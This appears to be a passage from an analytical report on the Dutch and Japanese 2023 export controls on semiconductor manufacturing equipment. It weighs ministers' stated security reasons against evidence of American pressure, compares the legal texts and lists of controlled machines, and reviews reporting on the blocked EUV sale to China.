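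The note leaves out the government's second and third aims, strategic dependence and technological leadership, for a legal reason. The EU regulation on goods with both civilian and military uses lets a member state add its own controls for public security or human rights, but not for commercial advantage. The ministry therefore had to justify the order on security grounds, whatever mix of motives it had.

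### Japan's explanation

On 31 March 2023, Yasutoshi Nishimura, who headed Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), announced a plan to add 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment to the control list, for exports to every region. The provisional English transcript is METI's *Press Conference by Minister Nishimura (Excerpt)* (2023). He cited the increasingly severe security environment, the need to supplement the Wassenaar Arrangement so that advanced chips did not go to military use, and recent trends in the export controls of "relevant countries". He also said that Japan was very competitive in this equipment and, as an owner of the technology, had a responsibility to the international community.

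A journalist said the United States had named China and asked whether Japan had China in mind. Nishimura replied that he had exchanged opinions with the United States, the Netherlands and others, and that Japan was introducing the measures it considered necessary "in light of the opinions exchanged". He said Japan was not trying to "keep step with, or follow suit with" the October US measure, because the content was different. He also said Japan did not "have any particular country in mind", because the new controls applied to all regions.

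Neither inference is sound. A government can respond to an ally's request by writing its own rule, so the difference in content shows only that Japan did not copy the American one. A rule that applies to every country can also mainly affect one. The next questioner made roughly this point, saying that about 30 percent of Japan's exports of chipmaking equipment went to China and that each sale of the listed items there would now need an individual licence. Nishimura replied that the same licence requirement applied to about 160 countries. He said the measure was a control and not a ban, and that exports would go ahead as usual where officials found no risk of military use. He expected only a limited effect on Japanese companies.

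Earlier in the same press conference, Nishimura had announced a ban on exports to Russia of goods that strengthen its industrial base. He named Russia and described the sanctions as a joint effort with Japan's G7 partners. This shows that the Japanese government could name a target and acknowledge acting with allies when it wanted to, and that it chose not to mention China minutes later.

### Why ministers would have said this anyway

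Whether convinced or reluctant, a government had reason to call the decision its own. In the Netherlands, showing independence won political support. Jan Klink, of the governing liberal party VVD, praised Schreinemacher in committee for insisting that the Americans would not decide what ASML could export. EU law also required a security ground for the controls, and trade law indirectly did too. China had already complained to the WTO about the American rules, and the Dutch ministers pointed out in their December answers to the Tweede Kamer that WTO rules contain an exception for national security. If Schreinemacher had attributed the Dutch controls to American pressure or industrial advantage, she would have weakened the defence she might need at the WTO.

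Whether convinced or reluctant, a government would want to avoid naming China in order to limit retaliation. The trade figure in Schreinemacher's letter shows why retaliation mattered to the Dutch, and Japanese companies sold a larger share of their machines to China than to almost any other country.

The admissions are more useful because the ministers had an interest in appearing independent. Schreinemacher told parliament that the American rules were among the things she was weighing, and Nishimura included other countries' controls among his reasons. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude that American action affected both decisions, but the phrase "changes the playing field" is consistent with several explanations of how. The ministers may have learned something from American officials about Chinese weapons, or they may have judged that a control that had been pointless alone was worthwhile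 once American firms were bound too. They may also have feared what Washington would do if they refused.

### Whether the reasons came before the requests

The framework of December 2020 is the best evidence for an independent Dutch judgment. Sigrid Kaag, then minister for foreign trade, wrote in *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking* (2020) that she was confidentially informing parliament of an additional strategic framework for exports of semiconductor technology. Her letter has the same date as the cabinet decision. It shows that a framework existed almost two years before the October 2022 rules, and eighteen months before Graves is supposed to have asked for a ban on DUV machines. The framework's contents were confidential in 2020, but members of parliament could read them, so misdescribing them two years later would have been risky for Schreinemacher.

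American requests go back further, however. *New US chip rules threaten European strategic autonomy*, an article in Clingendael Spectator, the magazine of a Dutch foreign policy institute, recounts that White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with Rutte in July 2019 and that he then agreed to keep EUV machines from China. ASML chief executive Peter Wennink also told NRC that the Dutch government had restricted EUV after American pressure, according to Euronews' *Dutch chip equipment maker ASML's CEO questions U.S. export rules on China* (2022).

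Schreinemacher gave a different impression in the Tweede Kamer question hour. She said that EUV was on the Wassenaar list and that this did not come from a bilateral agreement with the United States. Her statement is unobjectionable as a description of the list, but listing a machine only creates a licence requirement, and each government decides whether to grant the licence. Refusal of the licence stopped the sales, and Wennink and Clingendael Spectator agree that Washington was involved in that refusal.

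The framework dates from the middle of that dispute. In September 2020 a parliamentary committee asked about the status of ASML's licence application. Kaag (2020), in an earlier *Brief van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingssamenwerking*, replied on 27 October that the government never discussed pending applications, but would make a single exception in a confidential annex because this one was so important. The cabinet adopted its criteria less than two months later. If the "two years" of intensive talks that Schreinemacher described to NRC is roughly right, those talks also began around then. The Dutch thus had written reasons before Washington restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, but the United States had already made its request when they wrote them.

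Adopting the criteria did not lead the government to control immersion machines either, although EU law allowed it to add them to a national list. ASML sold €2 billion worth of its older machines to China in 2021, according to the South China Morning Post. Van der Lee's complaint has some merit here, because if the danger was plain from the MIVD's yearly reports, the government's delay needs explaining.

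Two explanations for the timing would be consistent with the Dutch government believing the reasons it gave. A Dutch control in 2021 would have left Nikon free to sell, so it made sense to wait for Japan. Chinese technology also advanced. In July 2022 the Canadian analysis firm TechInsights reported that SMIC had made a 7 nanometre chip, a generation that many people had thought out of reach without EUV. The March letter to the Tweede Kamer refers to "technological developments" but does not specify any. The general reasons came first and the decision on immersion machines came after the American request, but an outsider cannot tell what changed the government's mind.

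### Security assessments written for other purposes

Intelligence reports and national strategies are better evidence than a minister's defence of a particular order, because they were not written to justify it. The December letter to the Tweede Kamer lists the sources that officials use when judging risks, including reports by the MIVD and its civilian counterpart, the AIVD, and a government-wide assessment of threats from other states, whose second edition came out on 28 November 2022. In April 2023, a month after the March letter, the AIVD described China as the greatest threat to Dutch economic security, but the services had been warning companies and universities for years that China was acquiring technology through espionage, investment and research partnerships.

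These warnings show that Schreinemacher did not invent the concern about China to please Washington. They match her second and third aims, avoiding dependence and preserving leadership, better than the first. Warnings of stolen designs describe a threat to Dutch companies, but they do not show that a machine sold openly to a Chinese factory would help build weapons, which is the reason the government gave in the order.

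The Dutch government also treated chips as a security matter in its rules on investment. *Besluit van….., tot het nader bepalen van het toepassingsbereik van de Wet* is a draft decree under the law that lets ministers screen investments and takeovers for security risks, and it covers semiconductor technology and photonics, the technology of light. Screening who buys a Dutch chip company sacrifices far less business in China than refusing to sell machines there, so the decree is better evidence of concern about security than of willingness to lose sales.

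Japan had comparable documents. Parliament passed an economic security law in May 2022, five months before the American rules. Its four parts provide for securing supplies of critical goods, screening equipment used in essential infrastructure, supporting research on important technologies and keeping sensitive patents secret. The government later designated semiconductors as one of the critical goods. The law treats chips as a security matter, but mainly because Japan might run short of them, and none of its parts controls exports of chipmaking equipment. Nishimura controlled those exports under an older statute, the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act.

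The National Security Strategy, which the Japanese cabinet adopted on 16 December 2022, comes closer. It calls China's external stance and military activities Japan's "greatest strategic challenge". The strategy accompanied a large increase in defence spending, so it was not written to justify export controls, and the expense makes the judgment hard to dismiss as talk. The judgment also makes Nishimura's denial three months later hard to take at face value, because a government that saw China as its greatest challenge probably had China in mind when it restricted machines that China was buying in bulk. The strategy is limited as evidence because Washington had already issued the October rules and was pressing Tokyo to match them. But Japan has long worried about Chinese military power, and a negotiation about etching machines is unlikely to have caused a defence build-up of that size.

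### Whether the reasons fit the machines

The controls broadly cover equipment that matters for making advanced chips, as would be expected if the aim was to keep such chips out of weapons. The Dutch list in the Staatscourant includes advanced lithography machines, several kinds of deposition tool, the thin protective films that EUV machines use, and the equipment for making those films. The ministry expected about 20 licence applications a year after an initial adjustment period.

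The stated danger extends beyond the equipment on the control list. Many weapons run on older chips, and the first Dutch order left out older immersion machines that Chinese factories could still put to advanced use. In its *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023), ASML told investors that it would need licences only for its most advanced immersion systems and did not expect a material financial effect. Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer in April, when asked about ordinary chip technology, that she wanted to avoid needless disruption to supply chains and would consider further measures if exporting this technology proved harmful to security. The Dutch government later said in a ministerial answer to the Tweede Kamer that the controls concentrate on advanced equipment because the security risks lie there.

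Cost evidently helped to determine which machines were controlled. This does not count against the government's sincerity, since a government convinced of the need for controls would also try to protect its exporters. But a reluctant government would have controlled as little as Washington would tolerate, and its list could look identical from outside. Evidence that the Dutch or Japanese had controlled a machine without any American request would distinguish the two cases. Both governments kept the content of the talks confidential, so no such machine can be identified from their own statements.

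The reasons fit less well with those behind the October 2022 rules. Washington had controlled the technology itself because it thought nobody could reliably tell civilian from military buyers in China. The Dutch and Japanese ministers justified their licence requirements by saying that officials could examine each buyer and approve the harmless ones. Schreinemacher told the Tweede Kamer that the risk of undesirable use differs between transactions even within one country, and METI's minister promised permission wherever the check found no military risk. If they meant it, the two governments endorsed the American concern about weapons but rejected a central part of the American argument for how to address it. Their officials may instead have intended to refuse advanced Chinese factories as a matter of course, in which case the ministers had not told parliament or the press the real policy.

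## How far the Dutch and Japanese rules match the American ones

Neither ally copied the American rules. The American list of October 2022 had 11 types of chipmaking equipment, Japan's order of May 2023 had 23, and the Dutch order of June had six. Neither ally named China. The United States had also restricted the sale of older machines to advanced Chinese factories and the help Americans could give those factories. The allies adopted neither restriction. Nishimura cited the difference in content as a sign that Japan was not following Washington. But a government acting under pressure might have written a similar order if its laws gave it fewer powers than the Commerce Department has, or if it feared Chinese retaliation.

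### Why the Wassenaar Arrangement could not act

A new control on immersion lithography would ordinarily have gone through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members keep a common control list. Members can usually add items only once a year, and the process can take up to three years even in favourable circumstances (Allen and Goldston, *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, CSIS, 2025).

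In 2023, Russia could veto any addition. It faced extensive Western technology controls over its invasion of Ukraine and had little reason to approve new ones that would mainly hurt China. The European Commission complained that Russia had "blocked the adoption of important controls on emerging technologies". Jim Lewis, a former US State and Commerce Department official, called the arrangement "next to hopeless" in the July 2023 Reuters article *As Japan aligns with U.S. chip curbs on China*.

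Russia's veto also affected EU law, because the EU compiles its list of controlled civilian goods with military uses from Wassenaar and three similar bodies. An item that Russia blocks does not reach the EU list by that route. The Commission has acknowledged that it lacks the legal power to impose uniform controls, which left the matter to national law. According to the Internet Governance Project's *New Dutch semiconductor export controls, a global regime grows* (2023), the Dutch cabinet planned to send Wassenaar a confidential proposal anyway, while drawing up a national list and asking its EU partners to adopt the same measures.

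Wassenaar could not have adopted the American rules even without Russia, because its founding document provides that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". It could have adopted something like the Dutch or Japanese order, both of which are country-neutral. Both governments were used to writing controls in that form, so their choice of it in 2023 is only weak evidence that they disagreed with Washington about China.

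### The Dutch order

The order in the Staatscourant forbids exporting the listed equipment from the Netherlands without a licence from the trade minister. Export means taking goods out of the EU's customs territory, so a machine going to Germany needs no licence, while one going to Taiwan or the United States does. The exporter must name the destination, the recipient and the end user, and customs officials can ask for the sales contract and a statement of how the buyer will use the machine. The minister may attach conditions to a licence, and may withdraw it later for reasons of foreign or security policy.

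The order covers six kinds of equipment, along with the related software, technology and specially designed parts:

- lithography machines that meet certain technical limits;
- pellicles, the thin films that protect the patterned plate in an EUV machine;
- machines for making those pellicles;
- machines that deposit, one layer of atoms at a time, the metals that set a transistor's switching voltage;
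- machines that grow crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium at 685 °C or below;
- machines that fill gaps less than 25 nanometres wide with insulating material.

Only a few Dutch companies make any of these. Bits&Chips' *Dutch export limits announced, ASM affected as well* names two, ASML and the deposition-machine maker ASM. The ministry expected companies to file 24 applications at first, and estimated that the paperwork would cost them at most €54,000 a year.

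The lithography entry shows how precisely officials could draw the line. A machine with a 193-nanometre light source needs a licence only if its resolution is 45 nanometres or finer and it can align one pattern on another to within 1.50 nanometres. Officials calculate the resolution with this formula:

resolution = 0.25 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus. It cannot exceed 1 in air, but water raises it to 1.35 in modern immersion machines. The formula gives these machines a resolution of about 36 nanometres, which is within the control's 45-nanometre limit. A dry machine with an aperture of 0.93 has a resolution of 52 nanometres, which is outside it. Wassenaar's entry has the same limit but multiplies by 0.35 instead of 0.25, which puts the immersion machine at 50 nanometres and leaves it uncontrolled. The Dutch could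 therefore control immersion machines by adopting the Wassenaar entry with one constant changed.

The alignment limit exempted the older immersion machines. Alignment matters most to chipmakers without EUV, because each of their repeated exposures must line up precisely with the one before. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023) identifies the affected models as the TWINSCAN NXT:2000i and all later immersion systems. The older NXT:1970i and 1980i came under Dutch licensing only in September 2024, according to ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024).

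### The legal ground for the Dutch order

In March 2023, before the Dutch issued their order, Allen and Benson of CSIS guessed that the government would use Article 4 of the EU regulation on goods with civilian and military uses. That article lets a government require a licence for an unlisted item that is or may be intended for use in connection with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, or the missiles that carry them. Allen and Benson thought Washington had stressed China's nuclear weapons programme partly to remind the Dutch of this power. The cabinet could use it without a vote in parliament, where the governing coalition had a thin majority.

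The explanatory note to the Dutch rule in the Staatscourant cites Article 9 of the EU regulation, which the minister applied through Article 4 of the Dutch Strategic Goods Decree. Article 9, the public-security clause, lets a government control a whole category of goods without connecting any particular sale to weapons of mass destruction. The note mentions such weapons only once, alongside advanced military systems.

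CSIS was right that, in practice, the Dutch minister could act by ministerial order, although ASML had expected that parliament would have to pass new laws.

Article 4 is designed for individual sales that arouse suspicion, and Article 9 for adding goods to a list. A ministry that wanted to check every export of a machine, regardless of the buyer, would have chosen Article 9 whatever it thought of China's nuclear programme. This is a simpler explanation for the choice of clause than a rejection of the American argument about nuclear weapons.

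### The Japanese order

METI needed no new statute either, because the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 already required licences for listed goods and the ministry could add to the list by amending an ordinance. Nakagawa, Matsumto and Zhang (2023), in *Japan Tightens Export Regulations on Advanced Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, count an increase in listed chipmaking equipment from 10 categories to 33. METI took public comments for a month before issuing the final order.

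Of Japan's 23 additions, eleven are for deposition, four for lithography, three for etching, three for cleaning, one for heat treatment and one for inspection, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Japan's stated reason for adding them is international peace and security. Nakagawa and colleagues describe the new items as mainly equipment in which Japanese industry is strong. The Japanese list is longer than the Dutch one largely because Japanese companies make a wider range of machines.

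The Dutch and Japanese lists overlap where the two countries' industries do. Five of the six Dutch entries have a close counterpart in the Japanese text. Both governments calculate lithographic resolution with the constant 0.25 and set the limit at 45 nanometres. Both control machines that fill gaps narrower than 25 nanometres with a material whose dielectric constant, a measure of how it responds to an electric field, is below 3.3. It seems unlikely that officials in The Hague and Tokyo arrived at all these numbers separately. Two of the Dutch entries are numbered d.12 and d.19, although the annex has no others in the d series. This numbering would make sense if officials had taken the entries from a longer shared draft, but neither government has published one.

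The lists differ on older immersion machines. In the summary by Nakagawa and colleagues, the Japanese entry has no alignment limit, so it covers every modern immersion machine and goes further than the Dutch order did in 2023. Japan also had less to lose by going further, because ASML dominates the market for these machines and Nikon is a much smaller supplier.

Although the list applies to every destination, METI does not treat every destination alike. Exporters with good internal controls can get bulk licences, which cover many shipments at once, and the type available depends on where the goods are going:

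- For trusted countries, including the United States, a general licence covers permitted combinations of goods and destinations.
- For an intermediate group, exporters can use a similar licence if they have a compliance programme.
- For China and others in its group, a bulk licence covers only sales to the same customer in a continuing business relationship. Any other sale needs an individual licence.
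- For North Korea and similar destinations, no bulk licence is available.

Hogan Lovells' *Japan's New Chip Equipment Export Rules Take Effect* reports that exports to 42 countries and territories follow a simpler procedure. The order therefore makes selling to China harder than selling to an ally without mentioning China, but it leaves a way to sell to established Chinese customers. An exporter who ignores the rules can face up to ten years in prison.

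### The three sets of rules compared

The table compares the American rules of October 2022 with the two allied orders as they stood in 2023.

| | United States | Netherlands | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named target | China | None | None |
| Equipment list | 11 types, all for deposition | 6 types, including newer immersion machines | 23 types, including all modern immersion machines |
| Older machines for advanced chip factories | Licence needed for any item under American jurisdiction | Licence needed only for links to weapons of mass destruction and certain other uses, mainly military | Licence needed only for links to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses |
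| Nationals working abroad | Licence needed to support advanced chip production in China | No restriction specific to chips | No restriction on Japanese citizens who live abroad |
| Re-export from another country | Licence needed | No general control, though a licence can carry conditions | No control, though METI can seek voluntary agreements |
| Servicing | Americans need a licence, even to service foreign machines | Licence needed to export parts, software and technology for listed machines | Licence needed to export software and technology for using listed machines |
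| Licensing policy | Presumption of denial for Chinese-owned factories | Case by case | Case by case |
| Notice before equipment controls took effect | None | Two months | Two months |

The largest practical gap concerns older machines. If SMIC wants to buy an etching machine of a type that no government has listed for one of its 14 nanometre plants, an American supplier needs a licence and will probably not get one. A Japanese supplier needs no licence unless the machine contains enough American parts to bring it under American law. A Japanese engineer may install it, but an American colleague at the same company would need permission from the American government.

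Kevin Wolf, a former assistant secretary of commerce, testified to the US Senate in February 2023, before either ally had published its rules. He expected that the allies would not restrict their citizens from helping advanced Chinese factories, adopt an equivalent of the American list of restricted companies, or impose controls aimed at China's own production of chipmaking machines. As a result, he said, Dutch and Japanese companies could go on selling China goods and services that their American competitors could not.

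So the orders did only part of what Washington most wanted. The allies required export licences for the most advanced immersion machines, and Japan restricted some of the deposition and etching tools that its companies might have sold in place of American ones. But companies could still sell any unlisted machine as a replacement.

### Separate decisions or different legal powers

The omission of China is weak evidence of what either government thought of the country. One Japanese official told Reuters that Japan did not need to name China when "all you need to do is control the item", and that it could not sanction a country not involved in a conflict. Another feared that targeting China would provoke retaliation, such as a ban on Japanese electric cars.

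Fear of retaliation is a more convincing explanation than legal incapacity. In 2019 Japan removed South Korea from its list of trusted trading partners and required individual licences to export hydrogen fluoride and other chipmaking chemicals there. METI could clearly tighten licensing for a single country, and in 2023 it quietly set stricter licensing terms for China than for Japan's allies.

Legal limits explain more of the gaps in controls on re-exports and on nationals abroad. According to CSIS's *Key Differences Remain between U.S. and Japanese Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, Japan would have to amend Article 25 of its trade act to restrict Japanese engineers living abroad. Japanese law also does not control goods re-exported from a third country. METI can ask exporters to report such sales, but it cannot punish those that fail to do so.

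Japan had no counterpart to the American foreign direct product rule, and this had already undermined its controls on chemical exports to South Korea. A World Bank analysis cited by Allen and Goldston found that Japanese companies avoided those controls by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries.

But missing powers cannot fully explain the differences, because American officials had faced a similar limit and found a way around it. According to Allen and Goldston, American controls based on a product's use rather than its type had covered only weapons of mass destruction before October 2022. To restrict the work of American engineers, the Bureau of Industry and Security made the judgment, which Allen and Goldston call novel, that helping China make advanced chips "could involve 'support'" for such weapons. The engineers therefore needed a licence to help, even if they could not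 tell where the chips would end up.

The Netherlands already had controls on services connected with weapons of mass destruction. If the Dutch government had accepted the American reasoning, it could have argued that these controls covered ASML engineers at advanced Chinese factories. It could also have tried to restrict exports of older machines to those factories under Article 4 of the EU regulation, which CSIS had expected to be used. It did neither. Allen and Goldston report that none of the allies they studied regards support for advanced chip production as related to weapons of mass destruction.

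This is the clearest substantive disagreement between the American and allied rules. The Dutch may have thought the link between chips and nuclear weapons too remote, or doubted that a court would accept it. Either way, they made their own judgment and decided against the broader American approach.

In June 2023 Reuters reported that Washington might restrict what ASML could supply to certain Chinese plants more tightly than the Dutch did, using the American parts in ASML's machines as the legal basis. Keeping licensing in Dutch hands would have been a good reason to list the older immersion machines as well, but the alignment limit in the Dutch order left them out, which suggests that the government had other concerns too. According to Bits&Chips, Reuters also reported that the United States was not satisfied with the Dutch restrictions.

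The Dutch had apparently decided that those machines were not worth controlling, even at the risk of American intervention. They may have thought the older machines less dangerous, wanted to protect ASML's sales, or doubted that Washington would act. Whatever the reason, the omission is better evidence of independence than a minister's statement, because it carried a risk. But it shows only that the Dutch acted independently in limiting the controls, not that they would have adopted any without American pressure.

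The allies also influenced the American rules. In July 2023 the Biden administration was preparing to revise its October 2022 rules, partly to match Japan's broader list, and a person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that continuing talks with Tokyo were one cause of delay. The revision came that October and, according to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), added types of equipment that the original American list lacked. Japan's list would not have been longer than the American one if Japan had merely carried out American instructions. But the pattern also fits a bargain in which Japan agreed to restrict its companies only if American companies faced the same limits.

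Each order gave two months' notice, which is harder to reconcile with alarm about the danger. The Dutch note attributes the delay to the usual minimum period between publishing a rule and applying it, but Washington had given no notice of its equipment controls. Chinese companies used the time to buy equipment. According to a Financial Times analysis cited by Allen and Goldston, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Allen and Goldston conclude that the two governments' slowness "cannot be entirely attributed to insufficient legal authorities", and leave open whether to blame weak political will or poor American diplomacy. Both governments evidently did not consider the danger urgent enough to skip normal procedure, though that does not prove they were indifferent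 to it.

In practice, how closely the allied rules matched the American ones depended on the officials who handled licence applications. Neither order prevented them from refusing every sale to an advanced Chinese factory, and the Dutch had already refused all such sales of EUV machines. A&O Shearman's *The Netherlands joins the U.S. in restricting semiconductor exports to China* predicted that the Dutch would refuse licences for China even though they had announced no presumption of denial. A Japanese official, by contrast, told Reuters that Japan would allow exports whenever possible.

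The first Dutch decisions were less strict than A&O Shearman had expected. ASML held a licence to ship two of its newest immersion models, the NXT:2050i and NXT:2100i, in 2023. The Dutch government partly revoked the licence around the end of the year, which affected "a small number of customers in China", according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

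## Accounts of American pressure up to 2023

The 2023 orders do not show what American officials told the Dutch and Japanese in private, but journalists, researchers and a few participants have described parts of those talks. They often use the word "pressure" for four different things: sharing intelligence about a danger, asking an ally to stop a sale, offering something in return, and threatening consequences if the ally refuses. The difference matters for consent because an ally can turn down an offer and be no worse off than before, but may be worse off if it defies a threat.

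### The campaign against one EUV sale

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to ship an EUV machine, worth about $150 million, to a Chinese customer that several news outlets identified as SMIC. ASML never delivered it. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*, published in January 2020, gave the first detailed account of the American campaign to stop the sale. The reporters stated how many people had told them each part of the story.

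| What Reuters reported | Who told Reuters |
|---|---|
| The campaign began in 2018, after the Dutch granted the licence | Two sources |
| American officials looked for a way to block the sale themselves and held at least four rounds of talks with the Dutch | Three sources |
| The Commerce Department audited the EUV machine for American parts | Two sources, one of whom said the share was below the 25 percent threshold |
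| American and Dutch defence officials met several times | Two sources |
| Some meetings took place at the Dutch embassy in Washington in late 2018 and January 2019 | Two other sources |
| Secretary of State Mike Pompeo urged Rutte in June 2019 to block the sale | Three sources |
| Charles Kupperman, the deputy national security adviser, raised the sale at the White House on 18 July 2019, and Rutte received an intelligence report | One former American official |

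The best-known part of the story, the intelligence report, therefore rested at first on a single American source. Rutte's office and the White House declined to comment. Pompeo had said publicly in The Hague that "our ask" was for allies not to endanger shared security interests, but he did not mention chip equipment. Later articles, such as NL Times' *U.S. pressured Dutch PM, gov't to stop sale of ASML chip machine* (2020), repeated the Reuters account without adding sources for the White House meeting, so the number of articles does not show how well supported the story is.

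The Bloomberg journalists Baazil and Koc (2025) later supplied separate support in *De belangrijkste machine ter wereld*. They drew on more than a hundred people in the governments and companies involved, who spoke on condition of anonymity. They write that their important revelations always rest on several sources from more than one side of the negotiations. They also say they know the contents of the analysis Rutte took home, which stated that Chinese chips were several generations behind, that an EUV machine would let China close the gap in one leap, and that the resulting chips would greatly damage America's military lead. The Dutch could check the claim about chipmaking with ASML, but they had fewer means of checking the one about Chinese weapons.

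According to Baazil and Koc, the Americans also threatened Rutte, telling him that if the Netherlands made the "wrong choice", it would no longer receive American-made parts such as a laser that only Cymer of San Diego could build, and EUV production would stop. Rutte thanked them, expressed understanding and promised a careful decision. He had heard the request before. American and Dutch ministers had discussed it in The Hague a month earlier, and some months before that, Trump's security advisers had called the Dutch ambassador to the White House to make the same demand.

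Charles Martinet had published a milder version in January 2023 for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) in Washington. In his account, a senior American official warned the Dutch in 2019 that "good allies" did not sell China such machines, and added that ASML depended on American components whose export Washington had "the authority to restrict". This version is milder because the official does not say that Washington would use that authority. Martinet names no source, and the 2020 Reuters article does not mention a threat about parts. Reuters could not determine whether Trump had raised the sale with Rutte, while Baazil and Koc write that the message now came directly from the president, though they do not quote him. American officials probably did bring up the parts, but how bluntly is uncertain.

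Washington could have carried out such a threat without an extraterritorial rule, because ordinary American export law covers a laser leaving San Diego. But ASML could not have built EUV machines for anyone, including Intel, without the laser, so the United States would have harmed its own chip industry. That gave the Dutch some reason to think Washington was bluffing. Still, if they saw even a small chance that it would follow through, they had a strong reason to give up one sale to SMIC, whatever they thought of the intelligence.

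ASML's *Statement relating to recent book publication* (2025) calls statements in the book "highly inaccurate". Its specific denials concern an alleged offer to act on a government's behalf and an alleged breach of an agreement. They do not address the White House meeting, which Baazil and Koc do not say anyone from ASML attended.

### How the licence lapsed

The licence expired on 30 June 2019, eighteen days before Rutte's visit, so the intelligence report cannot have caused it to expire. A public Dutch database consulted by Reuters shows no new licence in the following eight weeks, when officials would normally consider a renewal. Reuters wrote that the Dutch decided against renewal shortly after the visit and that the pressure "appears to have worked". The reporters inferred this from the order of events.

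Sanne van der Lugt, a Dutch researcher on China, has given two accounts of when Rutte agreed to stop the sale. According to the 2022 article she co-wrote for Clingendael Spectator, he agreed after seeing the intelligence report in July. Van der Lugt (2024) writes in *Why ASML is the EU's most Important Bargaining Chip* that Washington had convinced him before the licence expired. The second account would give more weight to the earlier requests and less to the report. The Dutch government has never confirmed either account. In January 2020 ASML was still telling the broadcaster NOS that it was waiting for a new licence.

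The Dutch Ministry of Defence advised against the sale in its own analysis, dated 9 October 2020. *Small state influence in high stakes games*, a Leiden master's thesis (Van Veen, 2024), summarises the analysis, which was released through a freedom of information request. The ministry warned that two EUV machines would help China expand production of advanced chips and build an independent chip industry. It named target recognition, missile navigation, encryption and autonomous systems as possible uses, and feared that China might pass weapons on to other countries that NATO members would then have to defend against.

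This analysis is better evidence of what Dutch officials believed than any anonymous recollection, because they wrote it for colleagues at the foreign ministry rather than the public. It also preceded the cabinet's strategic framework on chip exports by ten weeks. But the licence had lapsed more than a year earlier, and the analysis records an urgent American appeal and describes the United States as the most important strategic security partner. Van Veen concludes that the ministry relied at least partly on American security analysis. Dutch defence officials evidently came to agree with Washington about EUV, though perhaps partly because of what Washington had told them.

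### The request to stop immersion machines

The Netherlands and Japan had public notice of a likely American request for controls on immersion machines nineteen months before the October 2022 rules. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, recommended that the United States, the Netherlands and Japan presumptively deny export licences for both EUV and immersion equipment. According to CSIS, the commission wanted to slow Chinese production of 7 and 5 nanometre chips and make it harder for Chinese factories to repair or replace their existing machines.

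Swanson reports that after October the White House also warned the allies that China could use their machines to make its own versions of the chips it could no longer buy from America. This argument was partly about danger and partly about keeping an American policy from failing. A Dutch minister could accept that the machines would undermine the October rules without accepting that the rules were necessary.

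Washington first tried to win over the Dutch through the Trade and Technology Council, where the EU and the United States coordinate policy. The attempt failed because the EU has no authority over its members' national security, according to *US-Dutch 'deal' on export controls reeks of coercion* (van Gerven, 2023), a Bits&Chips article relaying reporting by Politico. *EU-U.S. Convergence on China Chip Sanctions* (Nordin, 2023) reports that the Europeans rejected American language on China when the council met again in December 2022.

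According to Politico, Washington then turned to the Wassenaar Arrangement, where the Dutch objected to signing anything that singled out China. Van Gerven found this odd, since Wassenaar does not single out countries. Politico's sources may have been describing a separate agreement among a few members. In either case, the reported objection is consistent with the Dutch order of 2023, which names no country.

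The Dutch also wanted support from other European countries. Rutte consulted the German and French governments, and about a week before the January understanding, Dutch officials were still promising to coordinate with other EU members. They reached the understanding without a common European position. Van Veen argues that ASML made the Netherlands stronger, because Washington needed Dutch cooperation, but also more isolated, because other European governments had no comparable company to protect and little reason to share the risk of Chinese retaliation.

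American officials expected the allies to join the controls. Nordin reports that in late October 2022 Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary, suggested a multilateral deal might take nine months. The three governments reached their understanding in only three months, and Japan's order took effect almost exactly nine months after Raimondo spoke.

### Whether Washington threatened the Dutch in 2022

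Van Gerven argues that the Dutch had little choice in January 2023 because the foreign direct product rule was "dangling over the talks". In his account, they could write their own controls and perhaps keep a little room for manoeuvre, or Washington would block ASML's exports. However, he confuses that rule with the de minimis rule. Neither rule yet covered most of ASML's immersion machines, so his argument depends on what Washington might do next.

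Accounts disagree about whether American officials made an explicit threat. Martinet writes that Washington threatened holdouts with a rule against selling China equipment containing "even the smallest amount of US technologies". Nordin says more cautiously that American officials had suggested extending the rules to products with any American components or intellectual property. Neither names the officials. Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *Biden enlists Japan & Netherlands to fight US-China chips war* that the Trump administration had told allies it might have to take more aggressive measures if they did not sign. He thought it unlikely that Biden's officials had made such an explicit threat. He gives no source, and his wording suggests a judgment about the two administrations' styles.

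An explicit threat would have added little to what the Dutch already knew. The Commerce Department had audited ASML's EUV machine, looking for grounds to control its export. In November 2019, Reuters reported that officials were considering lowering the share of American parts that would bring a foreign product under US export controls. Dutch negotiators who remembered this could see in 2022 that Washington might again try to extend its jurisdiction.

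Those involved have said little in public. After the talks of 27 January, White House spokesman John Kirby said that they had covered the "safety and security of emerging technologies", aid to Ukraine and other matters, but would not say whether there was a deal (Fortune, 2023). Two weeks earlier, when a journalist asked about American pressure, Rutte replied that he did not recognise the feeling of being put under pressure, and that being a global player in semiconductors gave the Netherlands self-confidence and sovereignty in such talks. He was about to meet Biden, so he was unlikely to admit to feeling pressured.

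Dick Schoof, a later Dutch prime minister, was franker, saying in January 2025 that "the Biden administration pushed very hard", according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). He took office only in July 2024, so he may have meant the later rounds of talks. He also described the Netherlands and the United States as "aligned" on China policy. The remarks are compatible, because a government can agree with an ally about China and still resent how hard the ally pushes for a particular control.

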